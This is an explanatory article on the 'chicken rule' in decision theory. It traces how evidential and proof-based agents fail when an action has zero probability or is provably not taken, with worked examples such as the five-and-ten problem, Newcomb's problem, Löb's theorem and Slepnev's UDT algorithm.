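# The Chicken Rule in Decision Theory

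## How evidential decision theory values an action, and where it divides by zero

The chicken rule is an instruction that some decision theorists build into an idealised agent. If the agent can prove, or is certain, that it will not take an action, it takes that action at once. The rule has a technical purpose, though it looks perverse as advice. Several theories of choice value an action by what is true, or probable, on the assumption that the agent takes it, and this method fails once the agent has ruled the action out. The rule prevents that failure because an agent that follows it and reasons correctly never rules out any action.

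Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure of the outcome. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) as two particularly influential schools. Both recommend the action with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and an action's expected utility is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by probability. EDT and CDT differ in which probabilities they use.

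EDT uses probabilities conditional on the action. Ahmed, in *Evidential Decision Theory*, a book in the theory's defence, puts it in one line: "Do what you most want to learn that you will do." As a formula, the value of an action a is

E[U | A=a] = Σ u × P(U=u and A=a) / P(A=a)

where A is the action the agent takes, U is the utility it ends up with, P stands for the agent's own probabilities, and the sum runs over every possible utility u. For each u, one takes the probability that the agent does a and gets u, divides by the probability that it does a, and multiplies by u. The division discards the cases in which the agent does something else and treats the remainder as if they were all the cases there are. Schwarz, in the course text *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, states the underlying rule with a proviso: the probability of the act must be greater than zero. Most discussions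 of EDT never need to mention the proviso again. The chicken rule exists because of it.

CDT values an action by what it would cause, and ignores what the action is merely evidence for. In the version that Soares and Fallenstein describe in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), the agent has a causal graph with its own action as one node. To evaluate a, it cuts the arrows leading into that node, sets the node to a, and works out the consequences. This procedure never divides by the probability of a. It does require a graph, however, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that it is not obvious how to draw one with the agent's action as a single node, when the action actually arises from many transistors or neurons.

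The standard case where the two theories disagree is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. Neal (2026) states it roughly as follows in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*. A Predictor examines a participant and then prepares two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1 million if the Predictor expects the participant to take only that box, and nothing if it expects the participant to take both. The participant knows all this, and knows that the Predictor is usually right. After the boxes are prepared, the participant chooses whether to take only the opaque box or both.

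Suppose the participant is 95 per cent confident of finding the million after taking one box, and 5 per cent confident of finding it after taking two. Schwarz calculates the evidential value of taking one box as 1,000,000 × 0.95 = 950,000, and of taking two as 1,001,000 × 0.05 + 1,000 × 0.95 = 51,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box. CDT recommends taking both, because the contents are already settled and the second box adds $1,000 whatever they are. A friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both in either case. One-boxers answer that the people who take one box are the ones who get the million.

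Neal notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus. He thinks taking two boxes is right in any version that someone could run with present technology. But if the Predictor works by simulating the participant's thoughts, he thinks that taking one box is right and that CDT recommends it, because the participant may then be the simulation.

### Five dollars or ten

Division by zero can occur even in a very simple choice with no predictor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses one such choice, the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill and cares only about the money.

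Say the agent gives probability 0.6 to taking the ten and 0.4 to taking the five, and is certain that it gets the face value of whichever bill it takes. Then

E[U | A=10] = 10 × 0.6 / 0.6 = 10

E[U | A=5] = 5 × 0.4 / 0.4 = 5

and EDT recommends the ten. The 0.6 cancels. Had the agent given the ten a probability of one in a million, the value would still be 10, so a low opinion of its own chances of taking the bill does the agent no harm in this example.

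Now let the agent be certain that it will not take the ten, so that P(A=10) = 0. The event "takes the ten and gets 10 dollars" cannot be more probable than the event "takes the ten", so its probability is zero as well, and

E[U | A=10] = 10 × 0 / 0 = 0/0

The formula leaves the value of taking the ten undefined, which is different from zero or low. Dividing x by y means finding the number that gives x when multiplied by y. Here x and y are both zero, and every number multiplied by zero gives zero, so 10, 3 and minus a million all fit. The agent therefore has no value for the ten to compare with the 5 it computes for the other bill.

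EDT doesn't specify what the agent should do when an action has no defined value. A programmer might have it skip such actions and pick the best of the rest. That agent takes the five, so its certainty that it would not take the ten turns out to be correct, and it never gets the experience that might have changed its mind.

### How an action comes to have probability zero

There are two reasons to think that certainty about what it will do is hard for an agent to avoid, though one might expect a sensible agent never to be quite certain.

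Pruss (2026), in the 23 April blog post *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events*, considers a perfectly rational agent that chooses between A and B by comparing E(U|A) with E(U|B). If E(U|A) is larger, the agent has no chance of doing B, so P(B) = 0 and E(U|B) is undefined. This contradicts the assumption that E(U|B) is a number smaller than E(U|A), and it leaves the agent unable to make the comparison that EDT requires.

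Pruss is not entirely satisfied with the obvious reply that real agents are imperfect and always have some chance of choosing B by mistake. First, even an imperfect agent choosing between a donut and a year of torture might say that the chance of choosing the torture is zero, and it would be odd if this made choosing the donut impossible to justify. He leaves open whether this objection is a good one. Second, Good's Theorem, a result about the value of information, is usually read as implying that, under some independence conditions, a perfectly rational choice made with more information has an expected value at least as high as one made with less. This isn't guaranteed for imperfect agents, who may misuse what they learn. Using the theorem to draw conclusions about rationality therefore requires making sense of a perfectly rational agent, which is the agent with the undefined expectation.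 Pruss thinks a limit of ever less imperfect agents would probably work instead, though he would rather not need it.

The step from "no chance of doing B" to "P(B) = 0" has a gap, because P stands for the agent's own probabilities. For the agent to assign B a probability of zero, it must be sure that it is perfectly rational and know, before choosing, which option is better. Philosophers dispute whether a deliberating agent can have such beliefs about its own choice.

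The gap is easier to close for a computer program. A deterministic program always returns the same output for the same input. Soares and Fallenstein observe that if the environment is also deterministic, a sufficiently accurate description of it gives probability zero to every action except the one the agent will take. This can happen even if the agent isn't rational, as long as it has a good enough description of a world that includes itself.

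An agent may easily come across such a description. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012), Vladimir Nesov considers an agent that reasons in first-order logic and knows its own source code. There is a proof that the agent will take whatever action it ends up taking. In the simplest case, the proof traces the program step by step to its output. Nesov writes that the most one can hope for is that the agent does not find the proof before it decides. If it does, it can infer anything from the assumption that it acts differently, because in ordinary logic a false assumption implies every statement. It may then reject a good action because of a "spurious counterfactual", a statement about the action's consequences that is provable only because the agent provably does not take that action.

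If an agent assigns probability zero to every statement it can refute, then a proof that it will not take the ten makes the denominator zero.

### The rule, its origin and its name

Under the chicken rule, an agent that works with proofs immediately takes any action it can prove it will not take, and an agent that works with probabilities immediately takes any action to which it assigns probability zero.

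In *Troll Bridge*, Demski gives both versions and notes that they coincide when the agent assigns probability zero to everything it can disprove and a positive probability to everything else. EDT needs the second version because it specifies what to do in the one case where the formula gives no value. In the comments on his post *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (2017), which recasts this kind of agent in provability logic, cousin_it remarked that the explicit rule had dropped out and that he could no longer remember why anyone had needed it. Demski reminded him of the division by zero.

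Cousin_it is the forum name of Vladimir Slepnev, who had published the rule himself as the first step of an algorithm in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT, or updateless decision theory, is a family of theories in which the agent chooses by considering what follows if its algorithm gives a certain output. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program ever stops. Slepnev's agent uses it to find out whether a statement has a proof. He wrote Newcomb's problem as a short program that calls the agent's code twice, once to fill the opaque box and once to pay out. Both calls return the same answer, so this Predictor is never wrong. Before the agent looks for proofs about money, it checks whether there is any action it can prove it will not take. If there is, it takes that action.

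Slepnev credited the basic idea to Nesov and himself. Nesov wrote in a comment that he had found the explicit rule "sometime in April" of 2011, and worded it as "To avoid confusion, immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". He was not sure whether anyone had already published a proof using the condition. A few days before the post, Slepnev had proposed a thought experiment with an oracle, and Nesov had pointed out that the rule gave a much neater result there. Slepnev confirmed this account.

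The name comes from Slepnev's label for the step, "Play chicken with the universe". The dare is that if the agent ever proves in its own logic that it will not do a, it does a and makes the claim false. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, describes the effect as forcing the agent and the universe to be opaque. The rule differs from the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The game's payoffs depend on both players' moves, while the chicken rule concerns what one agent can prove about itself.

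Nesov also calls the rule a diagonal step, after the proof that no program can correctly predict whether any given program halts. For any proposed predictor, one can write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor is wrong about that program, so no predictor is right about every program. Similarly, an agent with the chicken rule takes an action if it proves that it won't.

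### What the agent's logic can and cannot prove

An agent that acted on the rule would take an action only because it had proved that it would not, which is a bad reason to act. The hope is that this never happens, and the argument that it won't depends on a property of the agent's logic.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. The usual example in this literature is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, which can also encode statements about programs and proofs. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is a stronger condition than consistency. For example, if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then adding the axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" produces a system that is still consistent but is unsound, because the new axiom is false.

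Suppose the agent's system proves "the agent does not do a". By the rule, the agent then does a, so the theorem is false and the system is unsound. A sound system therefore never proves that the agent will not take a particular available action, and the rule never applies. Slepnev first wrote that the system would be inconsistent, but changed the word to "unsound" after a reader corrected him. The system would be inconsistent only if it also proved that the agent does a, and nothing guarantees that it can prove this when the agent uses an oracle.

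The designer who reasons this way has to assume soundness from outside. The agent cannot establish as much for itself, and the reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. For a system such as Peano arithmetic, if the system proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then it proves P. Demski and Garrabrant write it in symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a trustworthy system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. This may be surprising, since the formula means only that a proof of P in the system can be relied on.

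Let P be a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1. Since 0 is not 1, "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" is equivalent to "0 = 1 is not provable", meaning that the system is consistent. If the system proved that sentence, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1 and be inconsistent. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The chicken rule has the same limitation. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including "the agent does not do a". To prove that the rule will never come into play, the agent would therefore have to prove that its system does not prove that sentence, and hence that the system is consistent. If the system is consistent, it cannot prove this. The designer may be confident that the agent will never take an action merely because it has proved that it won't, but the agent cannot prove it.

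## The chicken rule for an agent with probabilities

Demski's comment reminding cousin_it of the division by zero concerns an agent with "a prior over logical theories". Such an agent gives probabilities to mathematical sentences, including sentences about its own program, and EDT tells it to condition on each action in turn. Demski writes that the result may be ill-defined if the agent can prove that it will take a particular action. This is right, although the undefined value belongs to the other action. If the agent proves that it will take the five, then P(A=5) = 1, and computing E[U | A=5] means dividing by one. But the agent can then also prove that it won't take the ten, so P(A=10) = 0, and computing E[U | A=10] means dividing by zero.

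### The algorithm

With the chicken rule added, the agent works as follows.

1. Go through the available actions in a fixed order. If P(A=a) = 0 for some action a, take the first such action and stop.
2. Otherwise, compute E[U | A=a] for every action and take the one with the highest value, with some fixed way of breaking ties.

Step 1 ignores utilities. Suppose a one-dollar bill lies beside the five and the ten, and the agent gives probability 0.6 to taking the ten, 0.4 to taking the five and 0 to taking the one. The agent takes the one-dollar bill without comparing the three bills.

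For the algorithm to make sense, P has to assign probabilities to sentences such as "this program outputs ten". *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”*, a blog post that explains a paper by Paul Christiano and three co-authors, describes the usual way to define such a P. The definition uses a lottery over models, where a model is a complete mathematical world in which every sentence is either true or false. P(φ) is the chance of drawing a model in which the sentence φ is true. P is called coherent if some lottery of this kind defines it. A coherent P gives 1 to every tautology and 0 to every contradiction, and satisfies P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

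### Why every conditional expectation exists

Let T be the agent's theory, which consists of axioms for arithmetic and a description of the agent and its surroundings. T refutes a sentence if it proves the sentence's negation. Assume that T is sound and that P gives probability zero to exactly the sentences that T refutes. The argument is by contradiction.

1. Suppose P(A=a) = 0 for at least one available action, and let a be the first such action in the agent's order.
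2. P gives zero only to sentences that T refutes, so T proves that the agent does not take a.
3. By step 1 of the algorithm, the agent takes a, so T has proved a falsehood and is not sound after all.
4. So P(A=a) is positive for every available action, and no expectation requires a division by zero.

If there are infinitely many possible utilities, the sum in the formula must also converge. It does whenever the utilities are bounded.

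If the agent has at least two actions, it is also never certain that it will take a particular one, because the others always have some probability. This covers the case in Demski's comment as he worded it.

We can construct a P that meets the assumption. We list all the sentences that T does not refute and, for each one, choose a model of T in which it is true. We then give these models weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and define P(φ) as the total weight of the models in which φ is true. Every sentence on the list has positive probability, while a sentence that T refutes has probability zero because it is false in every model of T. No computer could carry out this construction, because no program can decide for every sentence whether T refutes it. But the argument uses only half of the assumption, that P gives zero *only* to refuted sentences. A program with limited time can satisfy this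 half by giving zero to a sentence only after finding a refutation. The guarantee therefore doesn't require the agent to know every consequence of its axioms.

If T is unsound, the agent may act on an error. Suppose T contains the false axiom "the agent does not take the five". Then P(A=5) = 0, so the agent takes the five, although it could have had the ten. If the false axiom were about the ten instead, the agent would take the ten and do well by luck. An inconsistent theory refutes every statement, so an agent using one would take the first action in its order.

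Suppose instead that T is sound, but P gives zero to some sentences that T does not refute. A computer that stores probabilities to six decimal places does this when it rounds one in ten million down to zero. If P gives zero to the agent taking an action that T does not rule out, the agent takes it, and no contradiction follows, because T never proved that it wouldn't. In Pruss's choice between a donut and a year of torture, a person who follows the chicken rule and gives zero probability to choosing the torture would choose it, even though they presumably didn't derive that zero from axioms.

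The other half of the assumption is that P assigns zero to every refuted sentence. *Troll Bridge* describes such a P as one that "respects logic". If P lacks this property, the expectations still exist, but they may be averages over impossible cases. Suppose T proves that the agent does not take the ten, while P(A=10) = 0.01. Then Step 1 does not apply. If P puts all of that probability on cases where the payoff is nothing, the agent values the ten at 0 and takes the five, which agrees with what T proved.

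### Putting a number in place of the undefined value

A programmer could leave out step 1 and have the program return a fixed number v whenever the denominator is zero. The agent's choice then depends on how v compares with the value of the action it is certain to take. In the five-and-ten problem, the agent assigns the bill it is certain to take its face value and assigns the other bill the value v.

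| Value v of an action with probability zero | Agent certain of taking the five | Agent certain of taking the ten |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | takes the five | takes the ten |
| 7 | takes the ten | takes the ten |
| 1,000 | takes the ten | takes the five |

When v is very low, the agent does whatever it was certain it would do, like the agent described earlier that skips actions without a value. Setting v to 7 gives the best row in the table, but only because it lies between 5 and 10. In a choice between 50 and 100 dollars, 7 would again be very low. To choose a good v, the designer must already know roughly what the best action is worth and that the others are worth less, which is most of what the agent was supposed to work out.

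Zero isn't a neutral choice either. Its position on the utility scale is arbitrary, because adding the same constant to every utility changes none of EDT's recommendations. Zero is lower than both payoffs when the agent chooses between gains of 5 and 10, and higher than both when it chooses between losses of 5 and 10.

If v is higher than any utility the agent could receive, an action with probability zero always wins the comparison, so this convention is another form of the chicken rule. Benson-Tilsen draws the same parallel for an agent that searches for proofs, using a formal symbol ∞ as the score of a refuted action. The drawback, shown in the bottom right cell of the table, is that an agent that was certain of taking the ten, and would have been right to take it, takes the five. Under the assumptions of the proof above, the agent is never certain of either action and so never makes this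 mistake, but an agent that rounds its probabilities might.

### Defined values and correct values

The proof establishes that E[U | A=10] is defined, but not that it equals the amount the agent would actually get by taking the ten.

Suppose T proves "if the agent takes the ten, it gets 10 dollars". Then T refutes "the agent takes the ten and gets some other amount", so P assigns that sentence probability zero. All of P(A=10) therefore falls on cases with a payoff of 10, and the probability cancels, as in the first five-and-ten calculation. Even if P(A=10) is one in a billion, the value of taking the ten is 10, and the agent takes it. The chicken rule works well here because it makes P(A=10) positive, and any positive probability gives the same value.

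Now suppose that T does not prove this, because the agent has no proof that the ten-dollar bill is genuine. A forged bill is worth nothing. Let the agent's probabilities be these:

- 0.999 that it takes the five, gets 5 dollars, and the ten is genuine
- 0.0001 that it takes the ten and the ten is genuine
- 0.0009 that it takes the ten and the ten is forged

Then

E[U | A=10] = (10 × 0.0001 + 0 × 0.0009) / 0.001 = 1

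and the agent takes the five. Its overall probability that the ten is genuine is 0.9991, so it is almost sure that 10 dollars are there for the taking, and yet it values taking them at 1. The two opinions are consistent because the cases in which it takes the ten contribute almost nothing to its overall opinion of the bill. Had P divided the 0.001 the other way round, the value would have been 9. By varying the division, one can produce any value from 0 to 10 without violating any assumption of the proof.

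An agent could form such beliefs if it thought it would take the ten only when something had gone wrong with its judgement. If it then takes the five, it gets no experience of taking the ten. Demski notes in *Troll Bridge* that an agent's beliefs conditional on improbable events may well be bad, since it has presumably seen few such events. This is a reason for versions of the rule that also apply to probabilities slightly above zero.

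### Probabilities that describe themselves

Step 1 of the algorithm consults P, so the sentence "the agent takes the five" is about a program that consults P, and P must assign it a probability. This kind of self-reference is known to cause paradoxes. Alfred Tarski showed in 1936 that no sufficiently expressive language can contain its own truth predicate, a formula that holds of exactly the true sentences. If it did, one could construct a sentence equivalent to the claim that it is itself not true.

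*Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*, by Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, proposes a way around this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2013 announcement of the work, *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*, includes an excerpt on the two usual responses. Logicians either discuss the truth of sentences in a separate, stronger language, or accept that some sentences are neither true nor false. The second response leaves a great many sentences undefined, and not only contrived ones. The paper instead uses a language that contains a symbol for its own probability function.

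Write P(φ) for the probability that the agent really gives to φ, and P('φ') for the expression inside the language that is meant to stand for it. Ideally, the agent would know its own probabilities exactly. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

a < P(φ) < b if and only if P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

No coherent P satisfies this principle. *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* gives the counterexample, a sentence G equivalent to "G has probability less than 1". If P(G) is less than 1, then by the principle the agent is certain that P('G') is less than 1. This is equivalent to G, so P(G) = 1. If P(G) = 1, the agent is certain that P('G') is less than 1, so by the principle P(G) is less than 1.

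Weaker kinds of self-knowledge can also lead to contradiction. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers the principle that an agent certain of φ is also certain that it is certain of φ. Take a sentence λ equivalent to "λ does not have probability 1", and suppose the agent is certain of λ. The principle then makes it certain that λ has probability 1, and hence that λ is false. It cannot be certain of both λ and its negation, so λ does not have probability 1. This conclusion is equivalent to λ, so the argument proves λ. Every theorem in the system has probability 1, so λ does too, contradicting the earlier conclusion.

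Christiano and his co-authors keep one direction of the ideal principle:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P('φ') < b) = 1

Under their reflection principle, the agent can place each of its own probabilities inside any interval around the true value, however narrow, but it may not know the exact value. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates this with the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." An agent that satisfies the principle gives the sentence a probability of 30 per cent. It is certain that this probability is between 0.2999 and 0.30001, and it assigns about a 30 per cent chance to its being slightly below 0.3. Logical inductors, which revise their probabilities for mathematical sentences day by day, treat such sentences similarly. According to *Logical Induction* (2016), their probabilities converge on the threshold in the sentence.

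The paper proves that a P with this property exists but doesn't show how to compute one. For any coherent P, one can list all true statements of the form a < P('φ') < b. Other probability functions may give probability 1 to everything on that list. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a result from topology, implies that at least one P gives probability 1 to everything on its own list.

### Infinitesimal probabilities

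Benson-Tilsen suggests that in this framework the chicken rule may only force an action to have infinitesimal probability, meaning a probability greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. No real number fits that definition, but some models of arithmetic contain quantities that do.

The five-and-ten problem shows how one arises. Suppose the agent is certain that if both of its conditional expectations exist, it will take the ten. It would then take the five only because of the chicken rule, so it is certain that

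the agent takes the five if and only if P('A=5') = 0

Suppose P(A=5) were 0.01. By the reflection principle, the agent would be certain that P('A=5') is greater than 0.005. It would then be certain that the rule does not apply and that it does not take the five, so P(A=5) would be zero, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument excludes every other positive number, so P(A=5) = 0.

Since the agent is now certain that it does not take the five, it is also certain that P('A=5') is not zero. But by the reflection principle, it is certain that P('A=5') is less than every positive fraction. In every model to which P gives any weight, the probability of taking the five is therefore infinitesimal.

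These models are nonstandard. *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls a theory standard if its natural numbers are the usual ones and its symbol for P approximates a real-valued function. In a standard theory, a probability smaller than every positive fraction is zero, so the agent takes the five. Since P assigns probability zero to the agent taking the five, it gives no weight to the standard theories.

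If the agent's program reads the real value of P(A=5), it finds zero and takes the five, the worse bill. The earlier proof that every expectation exists doesn't cover this case, because it assumed that P gives zero only to sentences that T refutes. An agent that meets this condition gives taking the five a positive probability, say 0.001. But it takes the five only if that probability is zero, so it must also give probability 0.001 to "P('A=5') = 0", a false statement about itself, which the reflection principle forbids. In this problem, an agent with a sound theory therefore can't use the chicken rule to keep the probability of the worse action positive and also satisfy the reflection principle.

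Infinitesimal probabilities do not fully solve the problem. A ratio of two infinitesimals can be an ordinary number, and the ratios are correct if the agent can prove what each bill pays, but otherwise they can be wrong. In the comments on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Gary Drescher gives an example with a sentence G equivalent to "G has probability less than 0.1". Action B pays 5. Action A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true. A reflective agent gives G a probability of 0.1, so if choosing A has no bearing on G, A is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Drescher describes a P that gives A probability zero and assigns probability 1 to the claim that the ratio P('G and A') / P('A') exceeds 0.5. If the ratio is 0.6, A appears to be worth 4, and the agent takes B. Drescher could find nothing incoherent in this P and concluded that some further condition would be necessary. The chicken rule does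 not supply one, since a P of this kind can treat P('A') as infinitesimal without treating it as zero.

Fallenstein replied that similar attempts had run into similar problems. The reflection principle constrains the agent's overall beliefs, but the agent might not still believe the principle on the assumption that it takes an action of probability zero. An obvious repair would be to have P assign probability 1 to the principle itself, stated for all sentences at once, since anything with probability 1 keeps that probability when one conditions on an event of positive probability. But according to the *Walkthrough*, a contradiction follows if a reflective P assigns probability 1 to its own reflectiveness. An Alignment Forum post whose title begins *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that even a small positive probability is too much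 if P must also believe in its own coherence.

Fallenstein doubted that one could ask for much more. Suppose the agent takes B because B is better, and its beliefs conditional on A also satisfy the reflection principle. Under those beliefs, A would still not be the best action, and the agent would have no reason to take it, even though the beliefs are about a world in which it does. The chicken rule allows at least one coherent story in which the agent takes A because P('A') = 0. But Fallenstein described this as "a world that assigns probability zero to itself".

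## The chicken rule for an agent that acts on proofs

Nesov and Slepnev devised the rule for an agent that has no probabilities at all, so the difficulties with self-describing probabilities do not arise for it. The agent is a program, A(), that returns an action. A second program, U(), describes the world. It runs A() somewhere inside itself and returns a utility. The empty brackets mean that neither program takes any input. The agent can read the source code of both, and to evaluate an action a it searches for a proof, in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, of a statement of the form

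A()=a → U()=u

for some number u. It then treats u as the value of a. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* (2015), point out a convenience of this method: nobody has to tell the agent where in the world it is. If U() contains a second copy of the agent, or a predictor that runs the same code, a proof about the outcome already takes this into account.

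### An action with every value at once

The arrow is the material conditional of ordinary logic, which is false only when its left side is true and its right side is false. If the agent does not take the ten-dollar bill, then "A()=ten → U()=u" is true for every number u. If the formal system proves A()≠ten, it can prove each of these conditionals in a step or two more. An agent that uses probabilities has no value for an action it has ruled out, but an agent that uses proofs can derive every value for it, and what it does depends on which value it uses.

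Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which a proof-searching program advises another program. The available outputs are High, Med and Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but the other program's code is a single line that always outputs Low. The adviser tries the payoffs from the highest down and looks for an action that provably leads to each. If it checks Med before High, it recommends Med, because the other program provably never outputs Med, which makes "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3" a theorem. The chicken rule relies on an agent's ability to falsify a proof about its own action by acting differently, so it doesn't help the adviser, which has no control over the other program's output.

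Checking that the agent believes only true conditionals would not be enough. A commenter on Slepnev's 2010 post *What a reduction of “could” could look like* imagined a world that pays 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for any other action. Suppose the agent believes that action 1 would pay 1 and that action 2 would pay 5. It then takes action 2, which makes both conditionals true, the first because the agent did not take action 1.

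### The five-and-ten derivation

An agent might still reason its way into such a position. Benson-Tilsen gives a derivation in which an agent without the chicken rule proves that it will take the five and then takes it.

Suppose the agent can find out whether any given statement has a proof. For each bill, it tries possible values one at a time and keeps the first it can prove. It starts with 5 for the five and 0 for the ten. Since this order is part of the agent's source code, Peano arithmetic can prove facts about it. The steps below all take place inside Peano arithmetic, and an asterisk marks those that depend on the agent's search order.

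1. A()=five → U()=5. This follows from the code of U().
2. The statement in step 1 is provable, since Peano arithmetic can check its own proofs.
3. \* The agent finds that proof, and so values the five at 5.
4. Suppose it is provable that A()=five.
5. Then it is provable that A()≠ten, because the program returns only one action.
6. Then it is provable that A()=ten → U()=0, because the left side is provably false.
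7. \* The agent finds this proof before any proof that gives the ten a different value, and so values the ten at 0.
8. Since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the five. So if A()=five is provable, then A()=five.
9. By Löb's theorem, A()=five.

Step 9 doesn't depend on the supposition in step 4, because step 8 has the form □P → P that Löb's theorem requires. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that the agent takes the five. If Peano arithmetic is sound, the agent does take it, and gets 5 dollars when it could have had 10.

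Every statement in the derivation is true. The agent's belief that taking the ten would have paid nothing is a true material conditional, and no experience contradicts it because the agent never takes the ten. The Alignment Forum's entry *Spurious Counterfactuals* calls such low opinions of an action self-fulfilling.

Steps 3 and 7 use knowledge of the search order, because the agent has to find the required proof before it finds a competing one. If the agent tried the value 10 first when evaluating the ten, it would immediately find the ordinary theorem A()=ten → U()=10, which follows from the code of U(), and step 7 would fail. Benson-Tilsen notes that the marked steps can't be available for every agent, since swapping the two bills throughout would then also prove A()=ten, making Peano arithmetic inconsistent. He then proves which search orders lead to the best action.

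### A searcher that looks only for the wrong proof

An agent might also get its proofs from a separate component. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, constructed a component that supplies only valid proofs and still makes the agent choose badly. He credited Benja Fallenstein as the first to see that spurious proofs were a problem.

In his example, U() pays 5 if the agent returns 1 and 10 otherwise. A program Q hands the agent a proof. The agent checks whether it is a valid proof that some action a yields a certain utility and that every other action yields no more than that. If so, it returns a. If not, it works out the problem in its own way. Q searches for a proof of just one statement, X:

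A()=1 → U()=5, and A()≠1 → U()≤5

Peano arithmetic proves X, even though the second half looks wrong because every other action yields 10. Suppose X is provable. Then Q finds the proof, and the agent accepts it and returns 1. U() equals 5, so the first half of X is true, and the second half is true because its left side is false. This reasoning can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if X is provable, then X". By Löb's theorem, it proves X, so Q finds the proof and the agent returns 1.

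Nesov commented that Q differs from a normal searcher only in ignoring the ordinary proofs, and that this is enough to make the conclusions of the spurious ones true. Such a searcher could also arise by accident. Slepnev imagines adding a long computation to the branch of U() that pays 10. The ordinary proof that this branch is better becomes longer, while the spurious proof stays about as short as it was because it doesn't need to examine that branch. A searcher designed to start with actions that are likely to have short proofs might then find the spurious proof first. A reader asked whether one could write a world that fools even an agent that goes through all proofs in order of length. Slepnev did not know, and he found gaps in another commenter's attempts to write one.

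The chicken rule prevents the failure in the original example. Suppose the agent first checks whether its system refutes either action, and suppose the system proves X. The system also proves from the code of U() that U() returns 10, which is more than 5, if the agent returns anything other than 1, so it can conclude that the agent returns 1 and that A()≠2. The chicken rule would then make the agent return 2, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore doesn't prove X. Löb's theorem no longer applies, because a proof of X would not make X true for this agent. Q would now search forever, so the designer would have to give it a time limit.

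### The algorithm with an oracle

The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* asks its oracle whether a formal system S proves a given statement. The oracle can answer because a program that searches all the proofs in S for that statement stops only if it finds one. The agent works in three steps.

1. If S proves A()≠a for some action a, return a.
2. For every action a, find a utility u such that S proves A()=a → U()=u. If some action has no such u, give up.
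3. Return the action with the highest utility found in step 2.

Slepnev's own instruction for giving up is to "break down and cry because the universe is unfair".

Slepnev proves two lemmas about Newcomb's problem, in which U() calls A() twice. Action 1 is taking only the opaque box, and action 2 is taking both boxes.

Lemma 1: S proves A()=1 → U()=1,000,000 and A()=2 → U()=1,000. Substituting 1 for both calls to A() in U() gives 1,000,000, and substituting 2 gives 1,000. The proof uses only the code of U(), so it is the same for an agent of any design.

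Lemma 2 is that S proves no other utility for either action. Suppose S proved A()=1 → U()=42 as well as A()=1 → U()=1,000,000. U() returns a single number, so S could combine the two conditionals and prove A()≠1. The agent would then return 1 in step 1, so A()≠1 would be false. A sound S therefore doesn't prove the conditional with 42. The same argument works for any other number and for action 2.

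The agent therefore gets past step 1, finds exactly one value for each action, and takes one box, which gets it a million. Slepnev says the proof carries over easily to many other simple problems, such as a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, where S can prove that both players make the same move.

A reader suggested leaving out step 1 and telling the agent to choose the best action among those that S does not refute. The reply was that such an agent might never consider all its actions. If S proved that the agent takes a certain action, S would also refute the others, and the agent would take the remaining action even if it was a bad one. The agent would be predicting its action from the laws of nature when it should be deciding which action is best.

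### Where consistency is not enough

Lemma 2 assumes that S is sound. Comments under the post show how much of the lemma would still hold if S were only consistent, which depends on the order in which step 1 goes through the actions.

Consistency is enough to ensure that S does not prove that the agent avoids the first action on the list. Call this action 1, and suppose S proves A()≠1. Then S also proves that this proof exists and that the agent's code responds to such a proof by returning 1. S therefore proves A()=1 as well, so it is inconsistent.

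The argument fails for action 2. Suppose S proves A()≠2. To conclude that the agent returns 2, S would have to prove that the agent reached the check for action 2, which means proving that S does not prove A()≠1. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which S can't do if it is consistent.

This gap matters in practice. An example is an agent that faces Newcomb's problem with one-boxing first on the list, where S is the consistent but unsound system from earlier, Peano arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent".

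- S proves that S is inconsistent, and therefore that S proves A()≠1.
- S proves that the agent responds to this by returning 1. So S proves A()=1, and hence A()≠2.
- The agent asks the oracle whether S proves A()≠1. Since S proves A()=1 and is consistent, the answer is no.
- The agent asks whether S proves A()≠2. The answer is yes, so it returns 2.

The agent takes both boxes and gets a thousand dollars without comparing the utilities. If both-boxing had been first on the list, the same reasoning with the actions swapped would have made it take one box. In both cases S is consistent, but it proves a false statement about what the agent does.

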